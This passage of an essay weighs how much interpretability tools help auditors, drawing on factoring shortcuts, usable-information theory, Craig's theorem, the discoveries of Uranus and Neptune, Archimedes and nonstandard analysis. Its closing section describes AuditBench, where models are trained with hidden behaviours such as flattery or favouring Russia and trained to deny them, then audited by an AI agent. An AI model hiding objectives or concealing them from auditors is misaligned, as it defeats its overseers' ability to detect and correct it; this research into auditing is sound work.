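There is also a shortcut, because 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or $90^2-7^2$, which equals $(90-7)(90+7)$. Pomerance suspected a trick of this kind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem. Looking for a better method takes time, and here it used up the time that the plain method needed.

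Even for someone who knows the shortcut, how much it helps depends on the number being factored. You subtract the number from each square above it, in order, until the result is also a square. For 8,051, this works on the first try. For 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, it takes 1,254 tries, whereas trial division by primes takes two. Most numbers have a small factor and few have one near their square root, as Pomerance points out. Someone who judged the shortcut by 8,051 alone would badly overrate it, and someone who judges NLAs by the Russian replies could make the same mistake.

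In the middle of the twentieth century, most textbooks largely ignored the factoring of big numbers. Pomerance summarizes mathematicians' attitude as "doable in principle, so what else was there to discuss?" People estimated that traditional search would take about $10^{20}$ years to factor one such number, $2^{251}-1$. In 1984 a better algorithm factored it in 32 hours on a Cray supercomputer, although the algorithm added no information about the number.

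### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Standard information theory has no place for the value of the hint, because it assumes a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They start with a family $\mathcal F$ of predictors that a given reasoner is able to use. Each predictor $f$ looks at an input $x$ and gives every possible answer $y$ a probability, $f[x](y)$. It can also predict without any input, written $\varnothing$. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family,

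$$H_{\mathcal F}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

where the penalty is small if $f$ gave the true answer a high probability. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is the improvement from seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal F}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal F}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal F}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal F$ contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal F$ contains only a simple kind of linear predictor, the quantity is essentially $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

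Suppose a landing light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The switches are set at random, and the reasoner can use only logistic regression, which gives each switch a weight and adds the results. Neither switch alone helps predict the light, so the best such predictor does no better than chance. The usable information is zero, even though the two switches completely determine the light. If someone adds a third input that records whether the switches differ, logistic regression can predict the light perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit, the maximum.

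In ordinary information theory, no calculation $t$ on data $X$ can increase the information they contain about anything else, $Y$. This is the data processing inequality, $I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$. Usable information can increase, however, because whoever computes $t$ does some of the reasoner's work. A simple predictor applied to $t(X)$ is equivalent to a more complicated predictor applied to $X$, one the reasoner couldn't have used. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about an opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could recover the text. But someone who can read and can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted message and a great deal from the plain text.

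The natural slope helped straight-line fits to the knot data in the same way that the third column helps with the light. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, explains more generally that a feature can't create information, only make existing information more usable.

SAEs and NLAs can be useful for the same reason. An NLA's text is a product of the activation it describes, so it can't reveal more about the model than the activation does to an unlimited reader. But people can't read activations, so for them the usable information in a raw activation is close to zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, for what one source adds beyond another. With Pando's symbols, the tool's usable contribution would be

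$$H_{\mathcal F}(Y\mid D,V,X)-H_{\mathcal F}(Y\mid D,V,X,W).$$

This can be well above zero even when the quantity in the Pando bound is zero. It also depends on the reader, so a tool that helps a human auditor may not help a strong language model that can already work out the same thing.

Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include some that ignore their input, which guarantees that extra input never hurts on average. It can still hurt in a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a per-case version of the measure, which is negative when a model would have done better without the input. Real investigators may not meet the requirement, because they can't always tell which leads to ignore, so extra input could hurt them even on average. In Pando, agents that read false explanations predicted slightly worse than agents that had none.

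More recent work also separates what a limited observer can learn from what looks random to it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can predict the data $X$ within a time limit $T$. They choose the one that gives the shortest total description,

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\ \big\{|P|+\mathbb E[\log 1/P(X)]\big\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program and the second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once you have the program. They call the length of the best program epiplexity, the structure that the observer can extract. The second term is time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random.

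Finzi and colleagues' clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed of $k$ bits into a much longer sequence of $n$ bits. The sequence contains only $k$ bits of ordinary information, but they prove that it has almost $n$ bits of entropy and hardly any structure for an observer limited to a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Like "83", the seed would be a hint that makes the task easy but adds little or no information for an observer with unlimited time.

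Another example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would run the rules, but a limited observer does better to learn recurring objects such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid predictably. Learning these objects helps the limited observer even though they add nothing to the rules. Researchers hope that SAE features play a similar role for activations. However, they can't use epiplexity to determine whether a particular feature will help with a particular problem. Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure an observer extracts, not whether the structure is relevant to a given task.

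Usable information still gives the NLA no credit in the case of the Russian replies, because it assumes that the reasoner finds the best predictor in the family without effort. An engineer could easily have run a language identifier, so the dataset already contained plenty of usable information about the fault. To measure how much a tool helps people think of the right check, we have to count the effort of the search.

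### What a list of leads saves

Suppose that a fault has 10,000 equally likely causes and that testing each one takes an hour. Working through them in random order takes 5,000.5 hours on average. Now suppose that a tool produces 20 leads, and that the true cause is among them 60 percent of the time. When it is, the searchers find it after an average of 10.5 hours. When it isn't, they lose 20 hours and then need another 4,990.5 on average for the remaining 9,980 causes. Before counting the tool's own cost, the expected search is

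$$0.6\times10.5+0.4\times(20+4{,}990.5)=2{,}010.5\text{ hours}.$$

With $N$ possible causes, $k$ leads and a probability $p$ that the leads include the true one, the saving simplifies to

$$\frac{pN-k}{2}$$

tests. It is positive only if $p$ is greater than $k/N$, which means that the tool's leads must do better than the same number of causes picked at random.

The 10,000 equal chances describe what the searchers know. The data on their disk may already determine the cause, which is how the tool can shorten the search by 60 percent without adding anything to the data. Relative to the searchers' uncertainty, the list gives them about 4.4 bits of information.

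The average search time understates the tool's benefit to someone with a deadline. The average search with the tool still takes about a year of full-time work, but an auditor may have only one 40-hour week, enough to test 40 of the 10,000 causes. The auditor's chance of success in that week is 0.4 percent without the tool and just over 60 percent with it.

The table shows what happens under other assumptions. Each tool produces 20 leads.

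| Possible causes | Tool | Hours without it | Hours with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Right 60% of the time, free | 5,000.5 | 2,010.5 |
| 10,000 | Right 60% of the time, costs 600 hours | 5,000.5 | 2,610.5 |
| 10,000 | Right 50% of the time, costs 10 hours | 5,000.5 | 2,520.5 |
| 200 | Right 60% of the time, free | 100.5 | 50.5 |
| 200 | The same, but each false lead takes 5 hours | 100.5 | 105.3 |
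| 40 | Right 60% of the time, free | 20.5 | 18.5 |

The second and third rows might be a white-box tool that someone has to train first and a language model that reads only the transcripts. The white-box tool gives better leads, but with 10,000 causes its extra ten percentage points save only 500 hours, less than the 600 hours of training, so the language model takes less time overall. If the laboratory spreads the training over a hundred such investigations, it adds only 6 hours to each. The white-box tool's total then falls to 2,016.5 hours, well below the language model's.

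False leads hardly matter in the first row. The searchers check an average of 13.7 of them, and each would have to take more than 200 hours to cancel the gain. With only 200 causes, the tool wastes more time than it saves if each false lead takes five hours. A false lead could take that long, because a good tool's wrong leads tend to be plausible, and people may be slower to give up on a plausible idea than on a random one. With 40 causes, the tool saves only two hours even if nothing goes wrong, so it isn't worth three hours of setup.

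The weakest assumption is that the searchers have no idea where to start, since a competent engineer would not test causes in random order. If the engineer's own first twenty ideas include the answer with probability $q$, the tool saves $(p-q)N/2$ tests, which is zero if the engineer's list is as good as the tool's. For the Russian replies $q$ could be high, but nobody has measured it. The calculation also assumes that a test can show whether a suspected cause is the right one. Where no test can, as with some hidden objectives, a longer list of leads can add to an auditor's suspicions without producing an answer.

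### Doing without the aid in principle

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about theories in the 1950s. Physicists explain what they observe by referring to things they can't observe, such as fields and electrons. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, considers an argument that theoretical terms, the words for such things, are unnecessary. These terms are meant to connect some observations with others. If they succeed, the observations are lawfully connected, so scientists could state that connection directly and drop the theory. If they fail, scientists have no need for them.

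The psychologist B. F. Skinner used this reasoning against theories of the mind. If a stimulus determines an inner state and the inner state determines behaviour, he argued, psychologists can save themselves trouble by studying how behaviour depends on the stimulus. Someone could make the same argument about a language model's activations.

In 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that makes half of the dilemma rigorous. It applies to any theory with precisely stated axioms and rules, however we divide its vocabulary into theoretical and observational terms. Craig showed how to construct a second theory that uses only the observational terms and has the same observational consequences.

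A machine works through everything that follows from the original theory and lists the purely observational results, $A_1, A_2, A_3$ and so on. The new theory has an axiom for each result, with $A_n$ written as $n$ copies of itself joined by "and". The copies don't change the meaning, but they let anyone check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies, running the machine until it has listed that many results, and comparing the last result with the repeated sentence.

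Craig's method uses the original theory to build a replacement that makes the theory look unnecessary. The replacement is much like a hindsight baseline. It is also impractical to use, since it has infinitely many axioms and includes every observational result in some form. Craig wrote that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". Hempel adds that scientists who used the replacement would lose the original theory's power to suggest new ideas.

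Hempel's main reply is that scientists also use theories to draw conclusions that are probable but not certain. In his example, a small theory holds that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also holds that white phosphorus ignites at 30°C. Other substances might share the first five properties, so the theory doesn't allow any observation to be strictly deduced from another, and Craig's replacement is empty. Yet a chemist who finds all five would conclude that the substance is probably white phosphorus and predict that it will burst into flame in warm air. Hempel concludes that the dilemma fails because it assumes a theory's only purpose is strict deduction between observations.

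Not everyone accepts the point about probable conclusions. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism*, a dissertation, rejects an argument that Craig's replacement can lose inductive power, but concludes that it can lose explanatory power on any of ten accounts of what an explanation is. There is a simple reason for doubting Hempel's example. Once the chemist has made the prediction, anyone can state a rule that links the five symptoms directly to the flame and never mentions phosphorus. But they would need a reason to put that rule, and not one of countless others, to the test. (Hempel himself later found the picture of theories behind the essay misleading, as Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, documents, though "not strictly untenable".)

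Craig's theorem shows that we can remove an aid without losing any deductive conclusions, but not how much longer the work would take. Kurt Gödel made a claim about this for arithmetic in 1936, without a proof. First-order arithmetic deals with whole numbers, second-order arithmetic also deals with sets of numbers, and each further level adds more abstract objects. He claimed that moving up a level makes some proofs enormously shorter, even when the theorem is only about numbers and can be proved at the lower level. According to *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, Parikh proved this for the first two levels in 1973 and Krajíček for all of them in 1989, using an unusual formulation of arithmetic. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim. For each level, there is an infinite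 family of theorems that the next level up can prove within some fixed number of steps. The original level can also prove each of them, but no fixed number of steps is enough for them all.

As a related example, let $S$ be the statement "$S$ has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex of symbols" (a googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros). If $S$ had such a proof, $S$ would be false, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if arithmetic is sound, $S$ is true and has no short proof. It does have a long one, which goes through every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and checks that none of them proves $S$. The argument above is short because it assumes that arithmetic is sound, which arithmetic can't prove about itself. A stronger system can prove what the argument needs, so it has a short proof of $S$.

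Gödel's result shows that an aid can matter a lot even when every answer is available without it. But logicians built these theorems to be hard at the lower level. Someone has to show case by case that the aids people actually use, such as the infinitely small numbers of nonstandard analysis, shorten proofs. Some statements about numbers can be proved only at the higher levels of arithmetic, so those levels are dispensable for the theorems in these families but not in general.

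The length of a proof is also different from the time it takes to find one. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of a given length. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) connects the letter to the P versus NP question, which is roughly whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A laboratory has a narrower question about an NLA, which is how much sooner it helps the laboratory's auditors find faults in its own models. The laboratory can answer that only by timing the auditors with and without the tool.

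## How science and mathematics have credited tools that later proved dispensable

The record of Uranus comes close to a timed comparison of eighteenth-century astronomers with and without a good telescope. For ninety years, astronomers who saw the planet took it for a star. Then William Herschel, a musician in Bath, looked at it through a better telescope and saw that it was not a star.

### Uranus

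Uranus is just bright enough to see without a telescope on a dark night. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, recorded it in 1690 and catalogued it as the star 34 Tauri. *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo, 2024) reports at least 19 sightings before 1781. The French astronomer Pierre Lemonnier recorded the planet eleven times without noticing that it had moved.

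Herschel made his own telescope. Bennett's *Herschel's Scientific Apprenticeship and the Discovery of Uranus* describes a long series of polishing experiments in 1778. The technique from experiment 170 produced the mirror Herschel was using on 13 March 1781, when he was searching the sky star by star for close pairs and noticed a star that looked too large. In his report, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Herschel*, he describes raising the magnification from 227 to 460 and then 932. The object grew in proportion, while the stars beside it did not, and four nights later it had moved.

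Herschel at first thought Uranus was a comet. His measurements over the next month showed its disc almost doubling in width, as an approaching comet's would, although the apparent size of Uranus hardly changes. So the telescope led him to the planet, but his measurements with it were misleading evidence about what he had found. By early April, Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, was writing of a "comet or new planet". Mathematicians settled the matter that summer by computing the object's orbit.

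Once astronomers knew about Uranus, they could do without Herschel's telescope. They could detect the planet's motion by comparing its positions on two nights, and Lemonnier already had the records to do this. The 19 earlier sightings are therefore something like a blind baseline that failed 19 times. The baseline is not quite fair, because those observers were measuring positions and had no reason to suspect a new planet. But Herschel didn't suspect one either, and his telescope still let him see that Uranus looked different from a star.

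Herschel objected when people called his discovery of Uranus a lucky accident. He wrote that he was examining every star in order, and "had business prevented me that evening I must have found it the next". Bennett agrees that the discovery was assured once Herschel had begun this survey in 1779 with such good equipment. If so, the telescope and the survey together deserve more credit than they would if Herschel had just been lucky that night.

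Herschel received nearly all the credit for discovering Uranus, including the Royal Society's Copley Medal and the right to name the planet. Maskelyne, who had some claim to a share, told him that the planet was "entirely your own". Adler Planetarium's *How Many People Does it Take to Discover a Planet?* argues that this leaves out the astronomers who tracked the object and the mathematicians who computed its orbit. *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, by Duerr and Mills, explains that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought naming one discoverer or one date is always arbitrary, because discovering a new kind of thing involves recognising both that it exists and what it is. Duerr and Mills think naming them is only difficult. For Uranus, we can say that Herschel noticed the object and others worked out what it was.

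Herschel's telescope was also credited as worth further investment. Maskelyne asked detailed questions about its mirrors and stand, and wrote that Herschel had shown instrument makers how good a telescope could be. Herschel took it to Greenwich, compared it with the telescopes there, and realised how much better his was. George III then gave him a stipend on the strength of that comparison as well as one famous success. The stipend let Herschel leave music and build larger telescopes.

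### Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the positions listed in astronomers' tables. The error grew from about half an arcminute in 1832 to more than two arcminutes later (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Loomis's *The Recent Progress of Astronomy*, an American account from 1850, describes how the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier traced the error to an unknown planet. Le Verrier had to locate the planet from its pull on Uranus, without knowing what path Uranus would have followed without that pull. He calculated how the planet would affect Uranus from every ninth degree around the ecliptic, the circle near which all the planets appear to travel. The errors nearly vanished only when he placed the planet in one region.

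Le Verrier's letter reached the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Johann Galle read out the stars he saw near the predicted position while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new star chart. *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) reports that within an hour they found one that was not on the chart. It was less than a degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted.

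The prediction and the star chart both contributed to this result, and a search in England shows roughly how much each helped. At Cambridge, James Challis had one of Europe's finest telescopes and a predicted position, but not the Berlin chart. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, had advised him to sweep a strip 30 degrees long and 10 degrees wide three times. The whole ecliptic is 360 degrees long, so the prediction had already ruled out eleven-twelfths of it. Challis still had to record every star and compare the lists later. In two months he made more than 3,000 observations. Two of them, from 4 and 12 August, were of Neptune, but he hadn't yet compared them. The chart let Galle and d'Arrest compare stars as they observed.

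Neptune was also in much older records. Galileo had noted it as a star near Jupiter in the winter of 1612–13. Joseph Lalande recorded it in Paris on 8 and 10 May 1795. The two positions didn't match, because the planet had moved, so he left out the first and marked the second as doubtful. After 1795, anyone could in principle have found Neptune by checking Lalande's catalogue against the sky, but the catalogue had about 50,000 stars. The American astronomer Sears Cook Walker found Lalande's observation in February 1847. He had calculated Neptune's path from observations made after its discovery, so he needed to consider only nine stars. Six of those were in a later catalogue, and a telescope in Washington confirmed that the most likely of the other three was no longer there.

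Using an observation from 1795, Walker calculated a much better orbit for Neptune, which differed from the one Le Verrier had predicted. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) gives the predicted average distances as about 36 for Le Verrier and 37 for John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician who had done a similar calculation. Le Verrier had also stated that the distance could not be less than 35. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, concluded that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had predicted and that "its discovery by Galle must be regarded as a happy accident".

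The claim caused outrage. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called it monstrous, and Harvard's president had asked Peirce not to announce it because it was so improbable. Peirce replied that an error in his calculations would be even more improbable. Adams thought that Peirce misunderstood how planets disturb one another. But Airy accepted that Le Verrier's orbit was wrong, and Carl Friedrich Gauss respected Peirce's position.

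Le Verrier's defence was more useful. Neptune had pulled noticeably on Uranus only between about 1812 and 1842, so the data could show where the planet was in those years but not much about the rest of its orbit. In that period, his predicted direction was never wrong by more than four degrees, and his distance was off by less than a tenth. Loomis accepted this but pointed out that Le Verrier had revised his limits on the distance after the discovery. By the original limits, Neptune was a different planet from the one he had predicted.

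The orbits that Le Verrier and Adams calculated for Neptune were wrong but still gave the right direction. Both men started from the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb that put the next planet about twice as far out as Uranus. To fit the data with such a distant planet, they had to give it too much mass and an elongated orbit. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) explains that both orbits had to come close to the real one while Neptune was disturbing Uranus. The excess mass partly made up for the excess distance.

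Peirce was right about the orbit but wrong to call the discovery an accident, because Galle needed only a direction. A random point on the ecliptic would have had a 1 in 180 chance of being within one degree of Neptune, and a 1 in 18 chance of being within ten. Loomis called the extreme closeness of the prediction accidental, but added that even a ten-degree error would not have surprised any astronomer. An error that size would still have left Neptune inside a strip like the one Challis was sweeping. Luck explains how quickly Galle succeeded, but perhaps little else. Peirce later showed that the real Neptune explains the motion of Uranus very well, including Flamsteed's observation of 1690, which the predicted planets had not fitted.

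The Royal Society gave Le Verrier the Copley Medal in 1846 and Adams the same medal in 1848. Adams's share of the credit is harder to justify if credit is for causing a discovery, because he published his predictions only after Galle had found the planet, and Galle never used them. Loomis says the names of Adams, Challis, Le Verrier and Galle should always be linked with Neptune. He omits d'Arrest, who had suggested using the chart, and Carl Bremiker, who had drawn it. The chart was a dull, general-purpose tool that anyone with enough patience could have replaced, and Bremiker has received almost none of the fame.

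Neptune's discovery was a misleading guide to how well the method would work on the next problem. Le Verrier applied similar reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit also had an unexplained motion, and predicted another planet close to the Sun. No such planet exists, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the motion. Percival Lowell then looked for a planet beyond Neptune because of supposed irregularities in the outer planets' orbits. Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto at Lowell's observatory in 1930, but Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo calculate that Pluto shifts Neptune's position by only a few thousandths of an arcsecond over a full orbit, which is too little to have caused the irregularities. Peirce's phrase fits Pluto much better than Neptune, because the search for Pluto succeeded even though the lead was false.

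### Archimedes and the lever

Mathematicians have to prove a lead, since they can't check it by looking as astronomers can. In the *Method*, a letter to Eratosthenes from the third century BC, Archimedes explained that he had found several theorems with an imaginary balance and proved them afterwards by geometry, because he did not regard the balance as proof.

His argument for the volume of a sphere goes as follows in modern notation. Take a sphere of radius $r$ and a point $A$ on its surface. Draw a cone with its tip at $A$, whose height and base radius are both $2r$, and a cylinder with the same height and base as the cone. Cut all three at a distance $x$ from $A$. The slices of the sphere and the cone have areas

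$$\pi x(2r-x)\quad\text{and}\quad \pi x^2,$$

which add up to $2\pi rx$. The cylinder's slice has area $4\pi r^2$.

Now treat the line through the middle of the solids as a lever that pivots at $A$. Leave the cylinder's slice where it is, at distance $x$, and hang the other two slices on the opposite side at distance $2r$. They balance, because

$$2\pi rx\cdot 2r=4\pi r^2\cdot x.$$

This holds for every slice, so the whole sphere and cone, hung at distance $2r$, balance the whole cylinder, whose weight acts at its centre, a distance $r$ from the pivot. The sphere and cone together must therefore have half the cylinder's volume. The cone alone has a third of it, which leaves a sixth for the sphere:

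$$\tfrac16\cdot 8\pi r^3=\tfrac43\pi r^3.$$

The weak point is the step from slices to solids, because slices with no thickness don't add up to a volume. Archimedes published a proof that avoids the lever and the slices. It bounds the sphere between simpler solids and shows that any volume larger or smaller than the stated one leads to a contradiction. Readers can check it without knowing about the lever. But this kind of proof can only confirm a value someone already has in mind, so Archimedes needed another way to find values to try. He wrote that finding a proof is easier with some prior knowledge of the question.

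For this reason, Archimedes thought Democritus deserved "no small share of the credit" for the theorem that a cone has a third of the volume of a cylinder with the same base and height. Democritus had stated the result without proving it, and Eudoxus later gave the first proof. Archimedes was less generous in the preface to *On the Sphere and Cylinder*, which says that no geometer before Eudoxus had noticed this property. He may have learned of Democritus's work later, or come to value unproved statements more when he was explaining how he had arrived at his own.

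Nobody knows how Democritus reached the result. Plutarch reports that he puzzled over whether neighbouring slices of a cone are equal, so he may have reasoned in a similar way. If he merely guessed, Archimedes's argument would justify crediting him for the idea but not for his method. Archimedes defended the balance separately, saying he was publishing it because he expected others to use it to find theorems that had not occurred to him.

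That hope had little chance of coming true, because most of the text disappeared from view until 1906, when the Danish scholar Johan Ludvig Heiberg read it beneath the writing of a medieval prayer book. For centuries mathematicians had only the polished proofs, and in the seventeenth century John Wallis suspected that Archimedes had deliberately hidden his method of discovery. By then mathematicians were developing calculus, which finds the sphere's volume in a line or two and made both the balance and the old style of proof unnecessary. Anyone judging from the surviving proofs alone would have given the balance no credit.

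### Bernstein, Robinson and Halmos

Leibniz used infinitely small numbers in the early days of calculus, and mathematicians later replaced them with limits. In the early 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson made them rigorous with nonstandard analysis, which adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the ordinary ones. Its transfer principle guarantees that a large class of statements are true of the enlarged system exactly when they are true of the ordinary one.

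In 1966 Robinson and his student Allen Bernstein used nonstandard analysis to solve a problem about Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space that the operator never takes a vector out of. When a space with complex coordinates has a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has one. Whether this is also true in infinitely many dimensions is a much harder question. Mathematicians knew it was true for compact operators, which finite-dimensional ones can approximate as closely as desired. Kennan Smith and Paul Halmos had asked whether an operator must have an invariant subspace if only its square is compact. Bernstein and Robinson proved that it must if some nonzero polynomial in the operator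 is compact.

Bernstein and Robinson began with a basis in which the operator's infinite matrix has only zeros more than one place below the diagonal. Compactness implies that some of the entries just below the diagonal become as small as you like, so at some infinitely large position $\nu$ the entry is infinitely small. Cutting the matrix off there gives a space with $\nu$ dimensions. Although $\nu$ is infinite, the transfer principle lets mathematicians treat this space as if it were finite-dimensional. Ordinary linear algebra then supplies a chain of invariant subspaces, each one dimension larger than the last. Bernstein and Robinson took the ordinary vectors infinitely close to each of these subspaces and showed that at least one of the resulting sets is an invariant subspace of the original space, neither zero nor the whole space.

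Halmos read the paper before publication and worked out a proof without infinite numbers. He replaced $\nu$ with a sequence of larger and larger finite numbers and took limits. His version is shorter, and it appeared directly after theirs in the same issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

Halmos's proof is a very clear hindsight baseline, because he built it by translating Bernstein and Robinson's. He later recalled having to "sweat" to extract the mathematical idea. He was an expert on the operators involved and had helped to pose the problem, but he hadn't solved it with standard methods. That is some evidence that the nonstandard approach helped, but it is weak, because Robinson was an exceptional mathematician and might have found another way to the proof.

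Bernstein and Robinson received credit for the theorem, which carries their names, and Halmos for the simpler proof. The episode had much less effect as an argument for adopting nonstandard analysis. In his memoirs, Halmos called nonstandard analysis a special tool, "too special, and other tools can do everything it does". In 1973 Victor Lomonosov proved a much more general theorem with a short argument that used neither nonstandard analysis nor Halmos's method.

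Halmos's remark is correct in the sense that any theorem proved with Robinson's numbers is also a theorem of ordinary set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, because mathematicians can construct the numbers within it. Edward Nelson made the point another way in 1977. He added the word "standard" to set theory, with new axioms for using it, and showed that any theorem stated without the word can be proved without the additions. Unlike Craig's replacement for a scientific theory, Nelson's result comes with a workable way to translate proofs.

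In 1986 C. Ward Henson and H. Jerome Keisler argued that many mathematicians drew the wrong conclusion from such results. Ordinary set theory is far stronger than most mathematics needs. When added to only the weaker principles that mathematicians normally use, nonstandard methods can prove theorems that those principles alone can't. In effect, they give access to the next level of arithmetic, and Gödel had said that moving up a level could greatly shorten proofs. So whether nonstandard analysis is dispensable depends on what mathematicians are allowed to replace it with. Similarly, an outside auditor who lacks the full training data may need an interpretability tool that a laboratory with the data could do without.

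Opinions about the practical value of nonstandard analysis still differ. Gödel predicted in 1973 that some version of it would be the analysis of the future, but most students still learn limits. It is used in probability theory, and Terence Tao and others have used closely related methods to study the structure of groups. Tao values these methods because they avoid the need to track many small error terms. Translating a proof into standard terms afterward doesn't show that the methods saved no effort.

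### Microscopes that agree and motors in the post

Philosophers of science long wrote far more about theories than about instruments. Ian Hacking helped change this with *Representing and Intervening* (1983). One of his examples is the small dark spots that blood platelets show under an electron microscope. The microscope itself might have produced the spots. Biologists put platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and examined them with a fluorescence microscope, which works on entirely different physical principles. They saw the same arrangement of spots in the same lettered squares. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern.

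After such a check, biologists could throw away either microscope and still have good evidence for the spots, yet nobody denies the discarded one credit. By Hacking's argument, a second route to the same answer is a reason to trust the first. So when a simple method reproduces an interpretability tool's finding, it supports the tool's reliability, even though it makes the tool unnecessary for that finding.

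How much agreement between two methods supports the tool depends on how independent the methods are. A sceptic can point out that people adjust instruments until they agree. For the Russian replies, the NLA and an SAE feature both indicated Russian at the word "next". This is encouraging, but both tools learned to rebuild activations from similar models, so they could share a fault more easily than an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope could. The mismatched training data was a more independent check.

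Davis Baird's *Thing Knowledge* (2004) argues that instruments themselves carry knowledge. In 1821 Michael Faraday made a wire rotate continuously around a magnet. He sent small working copies of the device to other scientists, who could see the effect without having his skill or accepting his explanation. In the 1830s Thomas Davenport, a blacksmith in Vermont, bought an electromagnet, took it apart and built a motor, although he knew little electrical theory. Baird concludes that the devices passed on knowledge that no text contained.

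An instrument lets people benefit from work they haven't done. This is true whether or not the instrument itself contains knowledge, which some would dispute because knowledge requires a believer and a motor has no beliefs. Whoever looked through Herschel's telescope benefited from 170 polishing experiments. Comparing a tool with a baseline on a single problem leaves out most of this benefit, because other people can use the same tool on other problems. Much of the credit for an instrument also belongs to the people who built it, since its users benefit from their work.

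### Counting prizes and discoveries

Nobel committees have often honoured instruments and methods. Ernst Ruska won a share of the 1986 physics prize for the electron microscope, which he had developed in the early 1930s. The inventors of the newer scanning tunnelling microscope shared the rest. The 2023 physics prize was for ways of making extremely short pulses of light (Gerhard, 2023, *Nobel Prize for Experiments With Light*). CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, says that over the past forty years the chemistry prize has gone most often to people who developed new research methods. In one classification of the science prizes from 1991 to 2011, 63 were for methods and 14 for theories, though 29 percent of those 63 relied on methods that already existed.

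Alexander Krauss has tried to measure how often discoveries depend on new tools, which prizes don't show because they reflect what committees value. Using data on more than 750 major discoveries, most of them Nobel-winning, he concludes that new methods and tools trigger breakthroughs by letting people see, measure and imagine things they couldn't before. The discovery of Uranus fits this well, and so does Neptune's if we count Le Verrier's calculation as a new method.

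But we can't work out from a list of discoveries how likely a new tool is to lead to one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 675 of 750 major discoveries, or 90 percent, each followed closely on a different new tool. If scientists had introduced 1,000 tools in that period, about two-thirds of them would have led to a major discovery. If they had introduced 100,000, fewer than one in a hundred would have. The list would be the same in both cases, but a funder choosing among new tools needs to know which is closer to the truth. The order of events also doesn't show that a discovery needed the tool. Scientists use new instruments for ordinary work too, so a new instrument would precede many discoveries even if it contributed nothing to them.

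Failed instruments are hard to count because people rarely write about them and museums rarely keep them. Herschel's records are an exception. In 1781, the year he discovered Uranus with a smaller telescope, he began one thirty feet long, for which he had at first planned a mirror four feet across. The first mirror he cast cracked as it cooled. On the second attempt, the furnace leaked molten metal onto the stone floor, which began to explode, and he gave up. Historians know about these failures largely because discovering Uranus had made him famous.

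## What controlled tests show about interpretability tools as search aids

Interpretability researchers can plant a flaw in a model, repeat the investigation hundreds of times with and without a tool, and count how often the investigation fails. Most of these experiments use AI agents as investigators, because human auditors are scarce and can't take part again once they know the answer. In some experiments, the agent has to find a flaw that nobody has described to it. In others, it answers a specific question about a model, which tests whether a tool provides useful evidence but not whether it helps the agent decide where to look.

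### AuditBench

All 56 models in *AuditBench* play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and giving researchers from Anthropic only praise. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess it. They taught the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing PRISM-4 behaving that way. To discourage confessions, they either trained the model to imitate evasive answers or used a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

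The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model and set that model's system prompt, and in twelve of the thirteen configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. In each configuration, the agent investigated each target model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs. The scoring is lenient, because a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one still counts as a success.

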